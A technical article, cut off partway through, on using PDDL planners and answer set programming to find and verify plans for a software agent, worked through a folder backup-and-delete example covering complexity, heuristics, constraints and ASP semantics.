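# Answer set programming and PDDL as tools for verifiable agent planning

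## Planning tasks, plans and what can be proved about them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Someone describes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes, and a general-purpose program searches for the sequence. Two formal languages for such descriptions are the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is read by programs called planners, and answer set programming (ASP), a language of logical rules read by programs called solvers. Because the description is explicit, a second program can check a proposed sequence against it, wherever the sequence came from. That makes the approach attractive for software agents, which are programs that act on files, accounts or machines on somebody's behalf and may get their plans from a language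 model, a large neural network trained on text.

The basic notation predates both languages. It comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 and which grew out of work on the mobile robot Shakey. PDDL descends from STRIPS, and Drew McDermott and colleagues wrote its first version in 1998, mainly to give all entrants in a planning competition the same input. ASP has its roots in logic programming. In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined the stable models of a logic program, later called answer sets, which are roughly the sets of facts that its rules support without circularity. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of planning with them to a 1995 paper by Subrahmanian and Zaniolo. Dimopoulos and colleagues showed in 1997 that the method could compete with the planners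 of the day, and Lifschitz coined the name "answer set planning" in 1999.

### Two folders and one backup slot

A planning task consists of a set of possible states, the available actions, a starting state and a goal. A state specifies the truth value of every fluent at one moment, where a fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's precondition true when the agent takes it.

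Suppose a software agent may delete a folder only after checking a copy of it. There are two folders, a and b, and one free backup slot that holds one copy. In the table, f stands for either folder.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy(f) | free | copied(f) | free |
| check(f) | copied(f) | checked(f) | nothing |
| delete(f) | checked(f) | gone(f) | nothing |

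At the start the only true fluent is free. Let the goal be gone(a). If we write each state as the set of its true fluents, the obvious plan runs like this:

{free} → copy(a) → {copied(a)} → check(a) → {copied(a), checked(a)} → delete(a) → {copied(a), checked(a), gone(a)}

Three steps is also the minimum. Only delete(a) makes gone(a) true, and it requires checked(a). Only check(a) makes checked(a) true, and it requires copied(a), which only copy(a) makes true.

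The task has seven fluents (free, and three for each folder) and six actions. The fluents allow 2⁷ = 128 states, but the agent can reach only seven: the start, three more on the way to deleting a, and three on the way to deleting b. None of the seven contains both gone(a) and gone(b), so no plan deletes both folders. We can also show this without listing states. Each folder needs its own copy action, and both copy actions need the free slot, which the first one uses up and no action frees again.

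Small changes to a description can greatly change these numbers. With ten folders and still one slot, there are 31 fluents and more than two billion conceivable states, but only 31 reachable ones. If each folder has its own slot, it can be untouched, copied, checked or gone independently of the rest. That makes 4¹⁰ reachable states, over a million, although thirty steps are still enough to delete all ten folders.

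### The task as a tuple

Up to the choice of letters, Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, define a planning task as

Π = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩

where F is the set of fluents, A the set of actions, I ⊆ F the set of fluents that are true at the start (all others are false) and G ⊆ F the set of fluents that must be true at the end. Each action x has a precondition pre(x), a set add(x) of fluents it makes true, a set del(x) of fluents it makes false, and a cost c(x), which is a non-negative whole number. Their preconditions may also require that a fluent be false, but the folder task has no need of that. For copy(a) the three sets are {free}, {copied(a)} and {free}.

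An action x is applicable in a state s if pre(x) ⊆ s. Taking it produces the state

s[x] = (s \ del(x)) ∪ add(x)

which means: strike out the fluents in del(x), put in those in add(x), and leave the rest as they were. A sequence x₁, …, xₙ is a valid plan if x₁ is applicable in I, each later action is applicable in the state that its predecessor produced, and the last state contains every fluent in G. The cost of the plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

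Definitions differ on what happens when an action's precondition is false, and the difference matters for an agent. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) lets any action occur at any time, but an action whose precondition is false has no effect. Under that convention, delete(a), copy(a), check(a), delete(a) solves the folder task because the first deletion does nothing. On a real disk, that deletion might remove data that has not yet been copied. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) uses the stricter definition above, which rejects the sequence at its first step.

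The definition also makes strong assumptions. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) lists them as the characteristics of classical planning: a single known starting state, one action at a time, instantaneous change, actions with only one possible outcome, and an environment that changes only through those actions. The folder task already doesn't quite fit the assumption of a single outcome. In the table, check(a) always makes checked(a) true, but the reason to check a copy is that the check might fail.

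### Five questions to keep apart

"Is the plan correct?" can mean several things, and the methods for answering them have little in common.

| Question | In the folder task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan valid? | copy(a), check(a), delete(a) is | One pass over the steps |
| Does any valid plan exist? | Yes for gone(a); no for gone(a) and gone(b) together | PSPACE-complete; NP-complete if plan length is polynomially bounded |
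| Is any plan cheaper? | At cost 1 per action, nothing costs less than 3 | PSPACE-complete in general |
| Does the planning model match the intention and the world? | Does checked(a) mean that someone could restore the copy? | No calculation settles it |
| Did the agent follow the plan? | Did check(a) really run before delete(a)? | Easy with a complete record, otherwise not |

The planning model is the formal description of the task in PDDL or ASP. A plan's existence, validity and cost depend only on this description, so they can be proved mathematically.

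Checking validity is easy when the plan is a plain sequence of actions. A validator, a program that checks a given plan without searching for one, starts from I. For each action, it tests the precondition and updates the state, and at the end it compares the last state with G. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Lin and colleagues note that checking still takes little computation when the description uses action schemas such as copy(f), since the validator need only match each step to a schema. In hierarchical planning, a plan must also arise by breaking larger jobs into smaller ones according to prescribed methods. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that even verification is NP-complete in this setting.

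### Why finding a plan is harder than checking one

This section uses three classes of problem from complexity theory. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

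Bylander proved that deciding whether a propositional planning task has a valid plan is PSPACE-complete. A propositional task has no variables in its description, so copy(a) and copy(b) are two separate actions. To show that polynomial memory is enough, Bylander first bounds the length of the plan. A task with n fluents has 2ⁿ possible states, so a plan of 2ⁿ steps or more would visit some state twice and could be shortened by removing the loop. To test whether one state can reach another within N steps, the procedure tries every state as a midpoint and tests the two halves in the same way. Halving 2ⁿ down to single steps takes n rounds, so the procedure never holds more than about n states in memory. However, it can be very slow. For the folder task, it could make up to 2⁵⁶ single-step tests for each candidate goal state, even though a person can write out the seven reachable states by hand.

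For the other half of the proof, Bylander translated any Turing machine computation that uses polynomial memory into a planning task. Fluents record the symbol in each memory cell, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. Actions carry out the machine's transitions. The goal is that the machine accepts its input, so a valid plan exists exactly when it does. A planner that solved every planning task quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

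The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions, all positive, and two effects. The exact complexity is still open for actions with one precondition and one effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week brute-force computation showing that, with six fluents, no shortest plan in this class needs more than 39 actions, while the general bound permits 63. Each action in the folder task has a single precondition, and Bylander gives a polynomial-time algorithm for such tasks as long as the number of goal fluents stays below a fixed constant.

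Much of the difficulty comes from long plans. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with d disks takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so a validator would have to step through 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks. Its work is proportional to the length of the plan, but the plan is far longer than the description of the puzzle. If plan length is polynomially bounded, the plan is short enough to serve as the proof that membership in NP requires, and plan existence drops to NP-complete, a result that Behnke and Steinmetz credit to Jonsson and Bäckström (1998).

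The complexity of planning also depends on how the bound on plan length is written. Lin and colleagues list the problem of deciding whether there is a plan of at most k steps as PSPACE-complete when k is written in binary and NP-complete when it is written in unary, as k strokes. Twenty binary digits can express a bound of a million steps, which would take a million strokes in unary. Planning in ASP is close to the unary case because the program sets out every time step up to its horizon, the maximum plan length considered.

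These results, which Bylander called "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", describe the worst case. Rintanen points out that sequential plans in practice are often of polynomial size and that good heuristics exist for finding them. A recent experiment supports this more optimistic view. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write search rules for each kind of task, in a form that guarantees plans of polynomial length. Their procedure solved 1,709 of 1,890 benchmark tasks, most within a second. Because of that guarantee, it can never cover the Towers of Hanoi, and it can cover the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban only if NP and PSPACE are equal, which nobody has ruled out.

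Deciding that a task is unsolvable is also PSPACE-complete. Anyone can check a plan that solves a task, but a report that no plan exists comes with nothing to check unless the planner or solver also writes a certificate, a proof that a small separate program can check. The argument about the single backup slot is a short example of such a proof, but larger tasks are not guaranteed to have one as short.

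Finding a lowest-cost plan can be harder than finding any plan. A courier can deliver every parcel by taking them one at a time, but finding the shortest round is harder. In the worst case, the two kinds of problem are in the same complexity class. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, show that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether any plan exists. The difference appears in specific domains. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) reports that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any plan exists in every domain of the third International Planning Competition except the card game Freecell, while deciding whether a plan of limited length exists is NP-complete in all of them.

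A shorter plan is enough to refute the claim that a given plan is the shortest, and it is quick to check because it has fewer steps than the given plan. Confirming the claim means ruling out every shorter sequence of actions. Lin and colleagues classify this problem as coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The argument does not carry over directly to cost, because a lower-cost plan may be far longer than the given one.

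Richer descriptions raise all these complexity figures. If actions can have several outcomes, as an accurate description of check(a) would require, Helmert and Röger give plan existence as EXP-complete (exponential time), even when the agent can always see which outcome occurred. With numerical fluents, the problem is undecidable in most variants, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every task. Variables also add complexity, because grounding, which replaces them with every relevant object, can make a description exponentially larger.

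### What lies outside the planning model

A proof about a planning model does not show that the model is the right one. Fidelity is the agreement between the model, the intention behind it and the behaviour of the world, and it can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose each folder gets its own backup slot while the goal remains gone(a). The six-step plan that copies, checks and deletes both folders is now valid, because G constrains only the fluents it lists, and the survival of b is not among them. With one slot, this omission was harmless because no plan could delete both folders. Fidelity also fails if the program behind check(a) compares file names without opening the files. The same plans remain valid in the model, but the backup may be worthless.

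An agent can also have a valid plan and fail to follow it. It may skip check(a), or run delete(a) on the wrong path. A monitor can catch these departures by checking each action just before the agent carries it out and blocking it if necessary, provided that every action goes through the monitor. After the run, comparing a log with the plan is as simple as checking the plan's validity, but the comparison is only as reliable as the log. A log that the agent writes about itself is weaker evidence than one that the file system keeps.

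## Describing a task in PDDL and searching for a plan

A task in PDDL usually takes up two files. The domain file holds what all tasks of one kind share, which for the folder agent means the fluents and the three actions:

```
(define (domain safe-delete)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types folder)
  (:predicates
    (free)
    (copied ?f - folder)
    (checked ?f - folder)
    (gone ?f - folder))
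  (:action copy
    :parameters (?f - folder)
    :precondition (free)
    :effect (and (copied ?f) (not (free))))
  (:action check
    :parameters (?f - folder)
    :precondition (copied ?f)
    :effect (checked ?f))
  (:action delete
    :parameters (?f - folder)
    :precondition (checked ?f)
    :effect (gone ?f)))
```

The problem file gives the particulars of one task:

```
(define (problem two-folders)
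  (:domain safe-delete)
  (:objects a b - folder)
  (:init (free))
  (:goal (gone a)))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. The predicate `copied ?f` yields one fluent per folder, and the action schema `copy` yields one action per folder. The `:requirements` line lists the language features in use, here basic STRIPS actions and typed objects. An action makes a fluent false if its effect lists that fluent inside `not`. The `:init` section lists the fluents that are true at the start, and all others are false.

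Predicate names don't affect which plans the planner finds. Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that only the initial state and the effects of actions determine when a predicate is true. Renaming `checked` to `blue` throughout would therefore produce the same plans. The files also contain no hints on how to search. *PDDL*, the 1998 manual by McDermott and colleagues, restricts the language to the "physics" of a domain, so in principle any planner can use the same files.

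In practice the files are less portable than that. Haslum warns that many planners misinterpret certain constructs or require small departures from the official syntax. Some don't allow the same object to fill two parameters of an action, which can make a solvable task unsolvable. If a file declares action costs, the plan validator VAL requires the keyword `:fluents` in the requirements, some planners require `:action-costs` instead, and others recognise neither. A validator can therefore reject a file that a planner accepts, or the reverse, before there is any plan to check.

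### The safety rule as a precondition or as a constraint

The rule that the agent may delete a folder only after checking its copy is a single line of the domain file, the precondition of `delete`. PDDL 3.0 offers another place for it. We can remove that precondition, so that `delete` is always applicable, and add a constraint on the whole course of events:

```
(:constraints
  (forall (?f - folder)
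    (sometime-before (gone ?f) (checked ?f))))
```

A plan is now valid only if the sequence of states it produces also satisfies the constraint. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) counts ten such operators, which were added to the language for the 2006 planning competition. Five of them depend only on the order of states, not on clock times. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define these five as follows, where φ and ψ are conditions on a state.

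| Constraint | Satisfied if | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | b is never gone |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | someone checks b at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | the slot is never freed a second time |
| sometime-before φ ψ | every state with φ has a strictly earlier state with ψ | check before deletion |
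| sometime-after φ ψ | every state with φ has ψ then or later | every copy eventually gets its check |

In the folder task as it stands, both versions of the rule allow exactly the same plans, because no action makes checked(f) false again. They differ once the domain grows. Suppose a colleague adds an action `wipe` that empties the disk and makes gone(f) true for every folder. If the colleague forgets the precondition, `wipe` gets around the rule. The constraint still applies, since it refers to the fluent gone(f) and covers any action that changes it. (Neither version helps if the author of `wipe` forgets to mention gone(f) at all.)

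Now suppose that an action `edit` changes a folder and makes checked(f) false, because the copy is out of date. The plan copy(a), check(a), edit(a), delete(a) satisfies the constraint, because checked(a) was true in an earlier state. The precondition blocks this plan, which is surely what the rule's author wanted. The precondition is therefore better for this rule, perhaps with the constraint as an additional check. A precondition is also easier to enforce during execution, because a monitor can test it on the current state alone. For sometime-before, the monitor must keep a record of earlier states, and no monitor can confirm a sometime-after requirement when it arises.

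Constraints are more useful for rules that aren't tied to a single action. In the previous section's task with a slot for each folder, one valid plan deleted b needlessly. Adding the constraint `(always (not (gone b)))` rules out that plan. Adding `(not (gone b))` to the goal would also rule it out, but if the domain had a `restore` action, that goal would allow a plan to delete b and restore it afterwards.

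### Compiling a constraint into fluents

Few planners accept constraints directly. The usual remedy is to compile them away by rewriting the task so that ordinary preconditions and effects enforce them. Mantenoglou and colleagues present two compilers and prove that the compiled task has the same valid plans as the original, except that one compiler appends a closing action to each plan.

The first, LiftedTCORE, uses regression. The regression of a condition through an action is the weakest condition that must hold before the action so that the given one holds after it. Regressing gone(a) through delete(a) gives "true", because the action always brings gone(a) about. Regressing it through copy(a) gives gone(a) back, because copying has no effect on it. For the constraint on folder a, the compiler adds a fluent seen(a), which records that some state so far had checked(a). It then makes two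 changes:

- check(a) also makes seen(a) true;
- delete(a) gets the precondition seen(a).

This is nearly the hand-written precondition, except that seen(a) records a past event and stays true after `edit`. The compiled task therefore has the same gap as the constraint.

The other compiler, LCC (Lifted Constraint Compiler), makes the same additions to every action and does not use regression. It detects a violation one step late. The agent can delete folder `a` without a check, but no action is applicable afterwards, including the special action `fin` with which every plan must end. This does no harm in a search, because the planner abandons that branch. However, a monitor that used these compiled preconditions would step in only after the folder had been deleted.

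To compare the compilers, Mantenoglou and colleagues generated 280 constrained tasks from the seven domains of the 2023 competition and gave the compiled versions to the planner LAMA. LAMA solved 246 of the tasks compiled by LCC, 238 by LiftedTCORE and 245 by TCORE, an older compiler that first grounds the task. TCORE's output averaged about 21,000 actions, compared with seven or eight action schemas for LCC and LiftedTCORE, which should make their output much easier for a person to read and debug. However, TCORE did best on another benchmark, which had hundreds of constraints per task.

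### Language levels and what planners support

PDDL grew with the competitions, and each version allowed authors to describe more of the world.

| Version | What it adds | Example for the folder agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, STRIPS part | Actions that make fluents true or false | The files above |
| 1998, ADL part | "Or", "not", quantifiers, conditional effects | `wipe` affects every folder at once |
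| 2.1 (2002) | Numbers, durations, a measure of plan quality | Folder sizes; copying takes ten minutes |
| 2.2 (2004) | Derived facts; facts that change at set times | safe(f) follows from other fluents; the slot becomes free at six o'clock |
| 3.0 (2006) | Constraints and preferences | Check before deletion; preferably keep b |
| 3.1 (2008) | Fluents whose value is an object | slot = a |

Edwin Pednault proposed ADL, the Action Description Language, in 1987 because STRIPS could not express effects that depend on the situation. Derived facts, also called axioms, are fluents that no action sets directly. Rules recompute them in each state. These rules can be recursive, and recursion is central to answer set programming.

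Most planners support STRIPS or a little more. The documentation of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, lists the ADL features, derived facts and action costs as supported, and numbers, time and preferences as unsupported. According to Planning.wiki's *The Fast Downward Planning System*, the planner also does not accept constraints or the `:safety-constraints` feature that PDDL already had in 1998. The International Planning Competition has similar limits. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the main tracks used disjunctions, quantifiers, conditional effects and negative conditions. Numbers have separate tracks, and for 2026 the competition limited numeric conditions to linear expressions. An author who needs numbers therefore has fewer planners to choose from, and also faces the undecidability mentioned in the previous section.

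Action costs are the only use of numbers that ordinary planners widely support. The rules of IPC-2008, the competition that introduced action costs, let an action increase a counter called `total-cost` by a non-negative amount but forbid numbers in preconditions and goals. In this fragment, an author can therefore ask for the plan with the lowest total cost but cannot write a condition such as "delete only if at least 5 GB remain".

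Even supported features can limit which search methods a planner can use. Fast Downward turns every "for all" in a precondition or goal into a derived fact, which some of its best methods for finding optimal plans don't support. Those methods therefore can't be used with the goal `(forall (?f - folder) (gone ?f))`, but they can be used with `(and (gone a) (gone b))`, which means the same thing here. Haslum advises using the simplest constructs that can express the problem.

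### From files to a search

Fast Downward works in three phases, described in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011). In the first, translation, the planner grounds the schemas, which gives six actions in the folder task, and looks for groups of fluents of which exactly one is true at any time. The fluents free, copied(a) and copied(b) form such a group, because there is a single slot and the only actions that affect it exchange free for one of the other two. The planner can therefore replace these three true-or-false fluents with one three-valued variable for the slot, which reduces the number of conceivable states from 128 to 48 without losing any reachable one.

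The second phase, knowledge compilation, builds data structures for the search. One lets the planner quickly find the actions applicable in a state. Another, the causal graph, records which variables depend on which others. For example, gone(a) depends on checked(a), which depends on the slot. Fast Downward got its name from its original method of estimating distances, which starts at the goals and works downward through this graph.

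In the last phase, the planner searches forward from the starting state, applying actions and storing the resulting states. All but tiny tasks have too many states to try them all, so the planner ranks them with a heuristic, a function h that estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal.

The max heuristic is an easily computed example. It is calculated as if actions never made anything false. A fluent that is already true gets the value 0. For any other fluent, take each action that makes it true and add the action's cost to the highest value among its preconditions. The lowest of these sums is the fluent's value. The estimate for the state is the highest value among the goal fluents. At the start of the folder task, with each action costing 1, copied(a) gets 1, checked(a) gets 2 and gone(a) gets 3. The estimate is 3, which is also the true distance.

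The algorithm A* always continues from the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state so far. With the goal gone(a), it proceeds like this:

| State that A* expands | g | h | New states, with g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| {free} | 0 | 3 | {copied(a)}: 1 + 2 = 3; {copied(b)}: infinite |
| {copied(a)} | 1 | 2 | {copied(a), checked(a)}: 2 + 1 = 3 |
| {copied(a), checked(a)} | 2 | 1 | {copied(a), checked(a), gone(a)}: 3 + 0 = 3 |
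| {copied(a), checked(a), gone(a)} | 3 | 0 | Goal reached |

The state {copied(b)} gets an infinite estimate because free is false there and no action makes it true, so the agent can never copy a. A* therefore discards it. If the goal is to delete both folders, the estimate at the start is again 3, although no plan exists, because the estimate ignores what actions make false and so misses that the first copy uses up the slot. Expanding the start state gives two successors, {copied(a)} and {copied(b)}, and both have infinite estimates. The queue is then empty, so the planner has established after a single expansion that the task is unsolvable.

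If there are ten folders with a slot each and the goal is to delete them all, an optimal plan has thirty steps, but the max heuristic still starts at 3 because it counts only the most distant goal. A* has to expand every state whose g + h is below 30, which is all but 31 of the 1,048,576 reachable states. Helmert and Domshlak's landmark-cut heuristic gives a much better estimate here. It finds sets of actions such that every plan must use at least one action from each set, and adds up their costs without counting any cost twice. In this task every plan must use all thirty actions, so the estimate at the start is 30. If A* breaks ties in favour of the smaller h, it finds a plan after expanding thirty states.

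### What the search guarantees

The search is sound with any heuristic, because it applies an action only in a state where the action's precondition is true and stops only in a goal state. A bad heuristic can make the search take hours longer, but any plan it returns is still valid, so the heuristic is a natural place for an untrusted component, such as code from a language model.

For A* to guarantee an optimal plan, the heuristic h must be admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Let C be the cost of an optimal plan. Until A* stops, its queue contains a state on some optimal plan that it reached at the lowest possible cost. This state's g + h is at most C because h does not overestimate. A goal state reached at a cost above C has g + h above C, so A* takes the other state first. When A* takes a goal state, the plan is therefore optimal.

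This argument depends on A* reconsidering a state if it later finds a lower-cost path to it. A* can skip this only if the heuristic is also consistent, meaning that taking an action never lowers h by more than the action's cost. The argument also depends on the search using the real costs. Fast Downward has an option that changes them, for example to 1 for every action, and the plan is then optimal for a different task.

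A search is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A finite task has finitely many states, so a search that records the states it has visited must end, and it misses a plan only if it wrongly discards states. The heuristic must therefore be safe, meaning that it returns infinity only for states from which the goal cannot be reached. Fast Downward's documentation lists these properties for each heuristic, including the following.

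| Heuristic | Admissible | Safe | Accepts conditional effects | Accepts derived facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Yes, without derived facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmark-cut | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Additive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal graph | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the max heuristic, the additive heuristic adds up the values of preconditions and goals. For the ten folders, it returns the exact cost, 30. But if the agent must first mount a backup drive, the heuristic counts the mounting ten times and returns 40, while the true cost is 31.

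### When a planner returns no plan

For years, Fast Downward's output did not reliably distinguish between a task with no plan and a search that failed to find one. Trappmann (2021), in *Newbe question about searches*, described running several of its searches on a task with known solutions. Some printed "Completely explored state space -- no solution!", and others then solved the task. The message appeared whenever the search queue ran empty, even if an unsafe heuristic had emptied it. In February 2026, gabi (2026) proposed in *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* that the planner determine from its settings whether an empty queue proves there is no solution. The developers added such checks, and the planner now distinguishes three outcomes: no solution exists, no solution exists within a given cost bound, and the search ended without finding one. The developers had not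 yet written the check for searches that run several others in sequence, so the planner never counts those as complete.

A search with a cost bound that finds no plan reports only "unsolvable within the bound", even if the bound never affected the search (simon, July 2026, *report unsolvability for bounded search algos if the bound was not used*). If we set a bound of 100 on the impossible two-folder task, the search runs out of states after one expansion, but the report still leaves open the possibility that a plan with a higher cost exists.

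Time and memory are the more common obstacles. A* keeps every state it has reached, so it tends to run out of memory on large tasks. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* assigns separate numbers to running out of memory (22), running out of time (23) and ending without a solution (12). Software that calls the planner should not treat any of these as evidence that the task is impossible. An agent that takes a timeout to mean that no safe plan exists may fall back on an unsafe one.

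The guarantees also apply to the algorithm, but its implementation may have bugs. In *Fast Downward 24.06.1 released*, Helmert (2025) announced a fix for a version that read one heuristic's options in the wrong order. The planner used a yes-or-no setting as the maximum number of states, so that limit became 0 or 1. Helmert asked everyone who had run experiments with that heuristic to repeat them. A separate validator can catch an invalid plan caused by a bug, but it cannot check whether a valid plan is optimal or whether a report of unsolvability is correct.

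When any reasonable plan will do, people usually give up the optimality guarantee for speed. The International Planning Competition, held every few years since 1998, has an optimal track for lowest-cost plans, a satisficing track that rewards lower-cost plans without requiring the lowest, and an agile track that rewards fast answers. LAMA, a satisficing planner from 2008 built on Fast Downward, combines the FF heuristic with an estimate based on landmarks, here meaning facts that must become true at some point in every plan. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Planner Museum* that LAMA still came fourth of 22 in the 2023 satisficing track and beat every entrant in the agile track.

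To measure progress, Lequen and colleagues ran 29 planners from ten competitions on tasks from 42 domains, with 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks. Fast Forward (2000) solved 537, the 2008 version of LAMA solved 644, and Levitron (2023) solved 953. The ranking varies greatly by domain, though. System R, from 2000, solves all thirty tasks in Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, while almost no other planner solves more than twenty. If one planner times out on an agent's task, it is therefore worth trying a very different one, and doing so does not make the result less sound.

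## Describing a task in answer set programming

PDDL planners have built-in support for actions and assume that fluents an action doesn't affect keep their values. An answer set solver such as clingo has neither feature. It reads logical rules and computes the sets of facts that fit them. An ASP program must therefore define time, actions and change explicitly. This creates more opportunities for mistakes, but it also allows rules that PDDL expresses awkwardly or not at all.

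### What counts as an answer set

An ASP rule has the form `head :- body.` and means that the head is true if everything in the body is true. The condition `not q` holds if q is absent from the answer set. That sounds circular, because the answer set is what the solver is looking for, and the 1988 definition by Gelfond and Lifschitz resolves the circle by testing one candidate at a time. Take a set S of atoms, which are statements without variables, and form the reduct of the program relative to S:

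1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not x` for some x in S.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from all other rules.

The reduct has no negation, so we can start with the empty set and keep adding the head of any rule whose body is already true. This yields the smallest set that satisfies the reduct. If it equals S, S is an answer set.

Consider the program `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.`, which has four candidates.

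| Candidate S | Reduct | Smallest set | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | `p.` `q.` | {p, q} | No |
| {p} | `p.` | {p} | Yes |
| {q} | `q.` | {q} | Yes |
| {p, q} | no rules left | {} | No |

The program has two answer sets, so it works as a choice between p and q. A program with the single rule `p :- p.` contains no negation, so its reduct is the program itself. Starting with nothing, we can never add p, because the rule requires p to be there already. The only answer set is {}. In ordinary logic, "p if p" also allows p to be true, but an answer set can't contain a fact whose only support is itself.

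Planning needs two more constructs. A choice rule such as `{p}.` lets the solver include p or leave it out, and is equivalent to `p :- not not p.` A constraint is a rule without a head, such as `:- p, q.`, and removes every answer set in which its body is true.

### The folder task as a program

The program below describes the task with two folders and one backup slot. An action at step T leads from state T − 1 to state T, and n is the horizon.

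```
#const n = 3.
folder(a).  folder(b).
action(copy(F))   :- folder(F).
action(check(F))  :- folder(F).
action(delete(F)) :- folder(F).

% Choose at most one action per step
{ occurs(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- T = 1..n.

% Work out the states
holds(free,0).
holds(copied(F),T)  :- occurs(copy(F),T).
holds(checked(F),T) :- occurs(check(F),T).
holds(gone(F),T)    :- occurs(delete(F),T).
ended(free,T)       :- occurs(copy(F),T).
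holds(X,T) :- holds(X,T-1), not ended(X,T), T = 1..n.

% Remove forbidden courses of events
:- occurs(copy(F),T),   not holds(free,T-1).
:- occurs(check(F),T),  not holds(copied(F),T-1).
:- occurs(delete(F),T), not holds(checked(F),T-1).
:- not holds(gone(a),n).
```

The choice rule allows one of six actions or none at each step, which makes 7³ = 343 candidate sequences at horizon 3. The rules in the middle part derive the states that follow from each sequence. The last of these rules, the inertia rule, carries a fluent forward unless something ends it. The constraints then remove every candidate that violates a precondition or misses the goal, leaving only one. The remaining answer set contains occurs(copy(a),1), occurs(check(a),2) and occurs(delete(a),3), as well as the states in between.

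The program has no answer set at horizon 2, which rules out only plans of up to two steps. At horizon 4 it has seven answer sets. Four are the same plan with an idle step at different points, two repeat the check, and one deletes the folder twice.

These counts are useful for testing. If someone forgets the inertia rule, the program still gives the right plan at horizon 3, because each action happens to need only the effects of the previous one. At horizon 4, the faulty program has no answer sets, while the correct one has seven. One correct plan is therefore weak evidence that a program is right, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

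The system plasp avoids rewriting such rules for each task by translating the PDDL task into facts about fluents, preconditions and effects, and combining them with a fixed set of rules. In *plasp 3*, Dimopoulos, Gebser and colleagues (2018) proved these rules sound and complete for each horizon, meaning that every plan of that length corresponds to exactly one answer set, and every answer set to a plan. The proof is needed only once, whereas a program written by hand for one task has no such guarantee.

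### Indirect effects and recursive definitions

Suppose folder c lies inside folder a. Deleting a then also removes c, and one rule covers this at any depth of nesting:

```
holds(gone(G),T) :- inside(G,F), holds(gone(F),T).
```

This is an indirect effect because c does not appear in any action. PDDL has derived facts, but actions cannot set them directly, so `gone` would have to be split into two predicates. In ASP, the same fluent can change both directly and indirectly.

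The rule also exposes a gap in the safety precondition, which tests only the copy of the folder that the agent deletes. A constraint on the whole course of events closes it:

```
:- holds(gone(F),T), not holds(checked(F),S) : S = 0..T-1.
```

This is the sometime-before constraint of PDDL 3.0, and it needs no compilation here because all time steps are already in the program. With this constraint the task has no plan, because the program does not yet have a rule that a copy of `a` includes c. Adding two rules that pass `copied` and `checked` from a folder to its contents restores the plan.

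Recursion works just as well for damage that spreads through dependencies:

```
down(S,T) :- needs(S,F), holds(gone(F),T).
down(S,T) :- needs(S,R), down(R,T).
:- down(payroll,T).
```

If payroll needs a database and the database needs folder `a`, no plan may delete `a`, because that would take payroll down. Suppose a login service and a user directory also need each other, but neither depends on `a`. They stay up, because the only reason for either to be down would be that the other is down. Answer set semantics excludes such circular support, as in the rule `p :- p`, whereas a translation into ordinary propositional logic needs extra formulas to exclude it. Every fact in an answer set has a derivation, which can also serve as its justification.

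PDDL's derived facts can express the same recursion, although, as mentioned earlier, some of the best methods for finding optimal plans don't support them.

ASP is also more flexible about inertia. *Task Planning in Robotics* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that can open a door only while standing next to it. In PDDL, every action needs an extra effect to cancel this ability afterwards. The ASP version just omits the inertia rule for it.

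### Uncertain outcomes

The folder program assumes that every check succeeds. To allow for failure, we can turn the effect into a choice:

```
{ holds(checked(F),T) } :- occurs(check(F),T).
```

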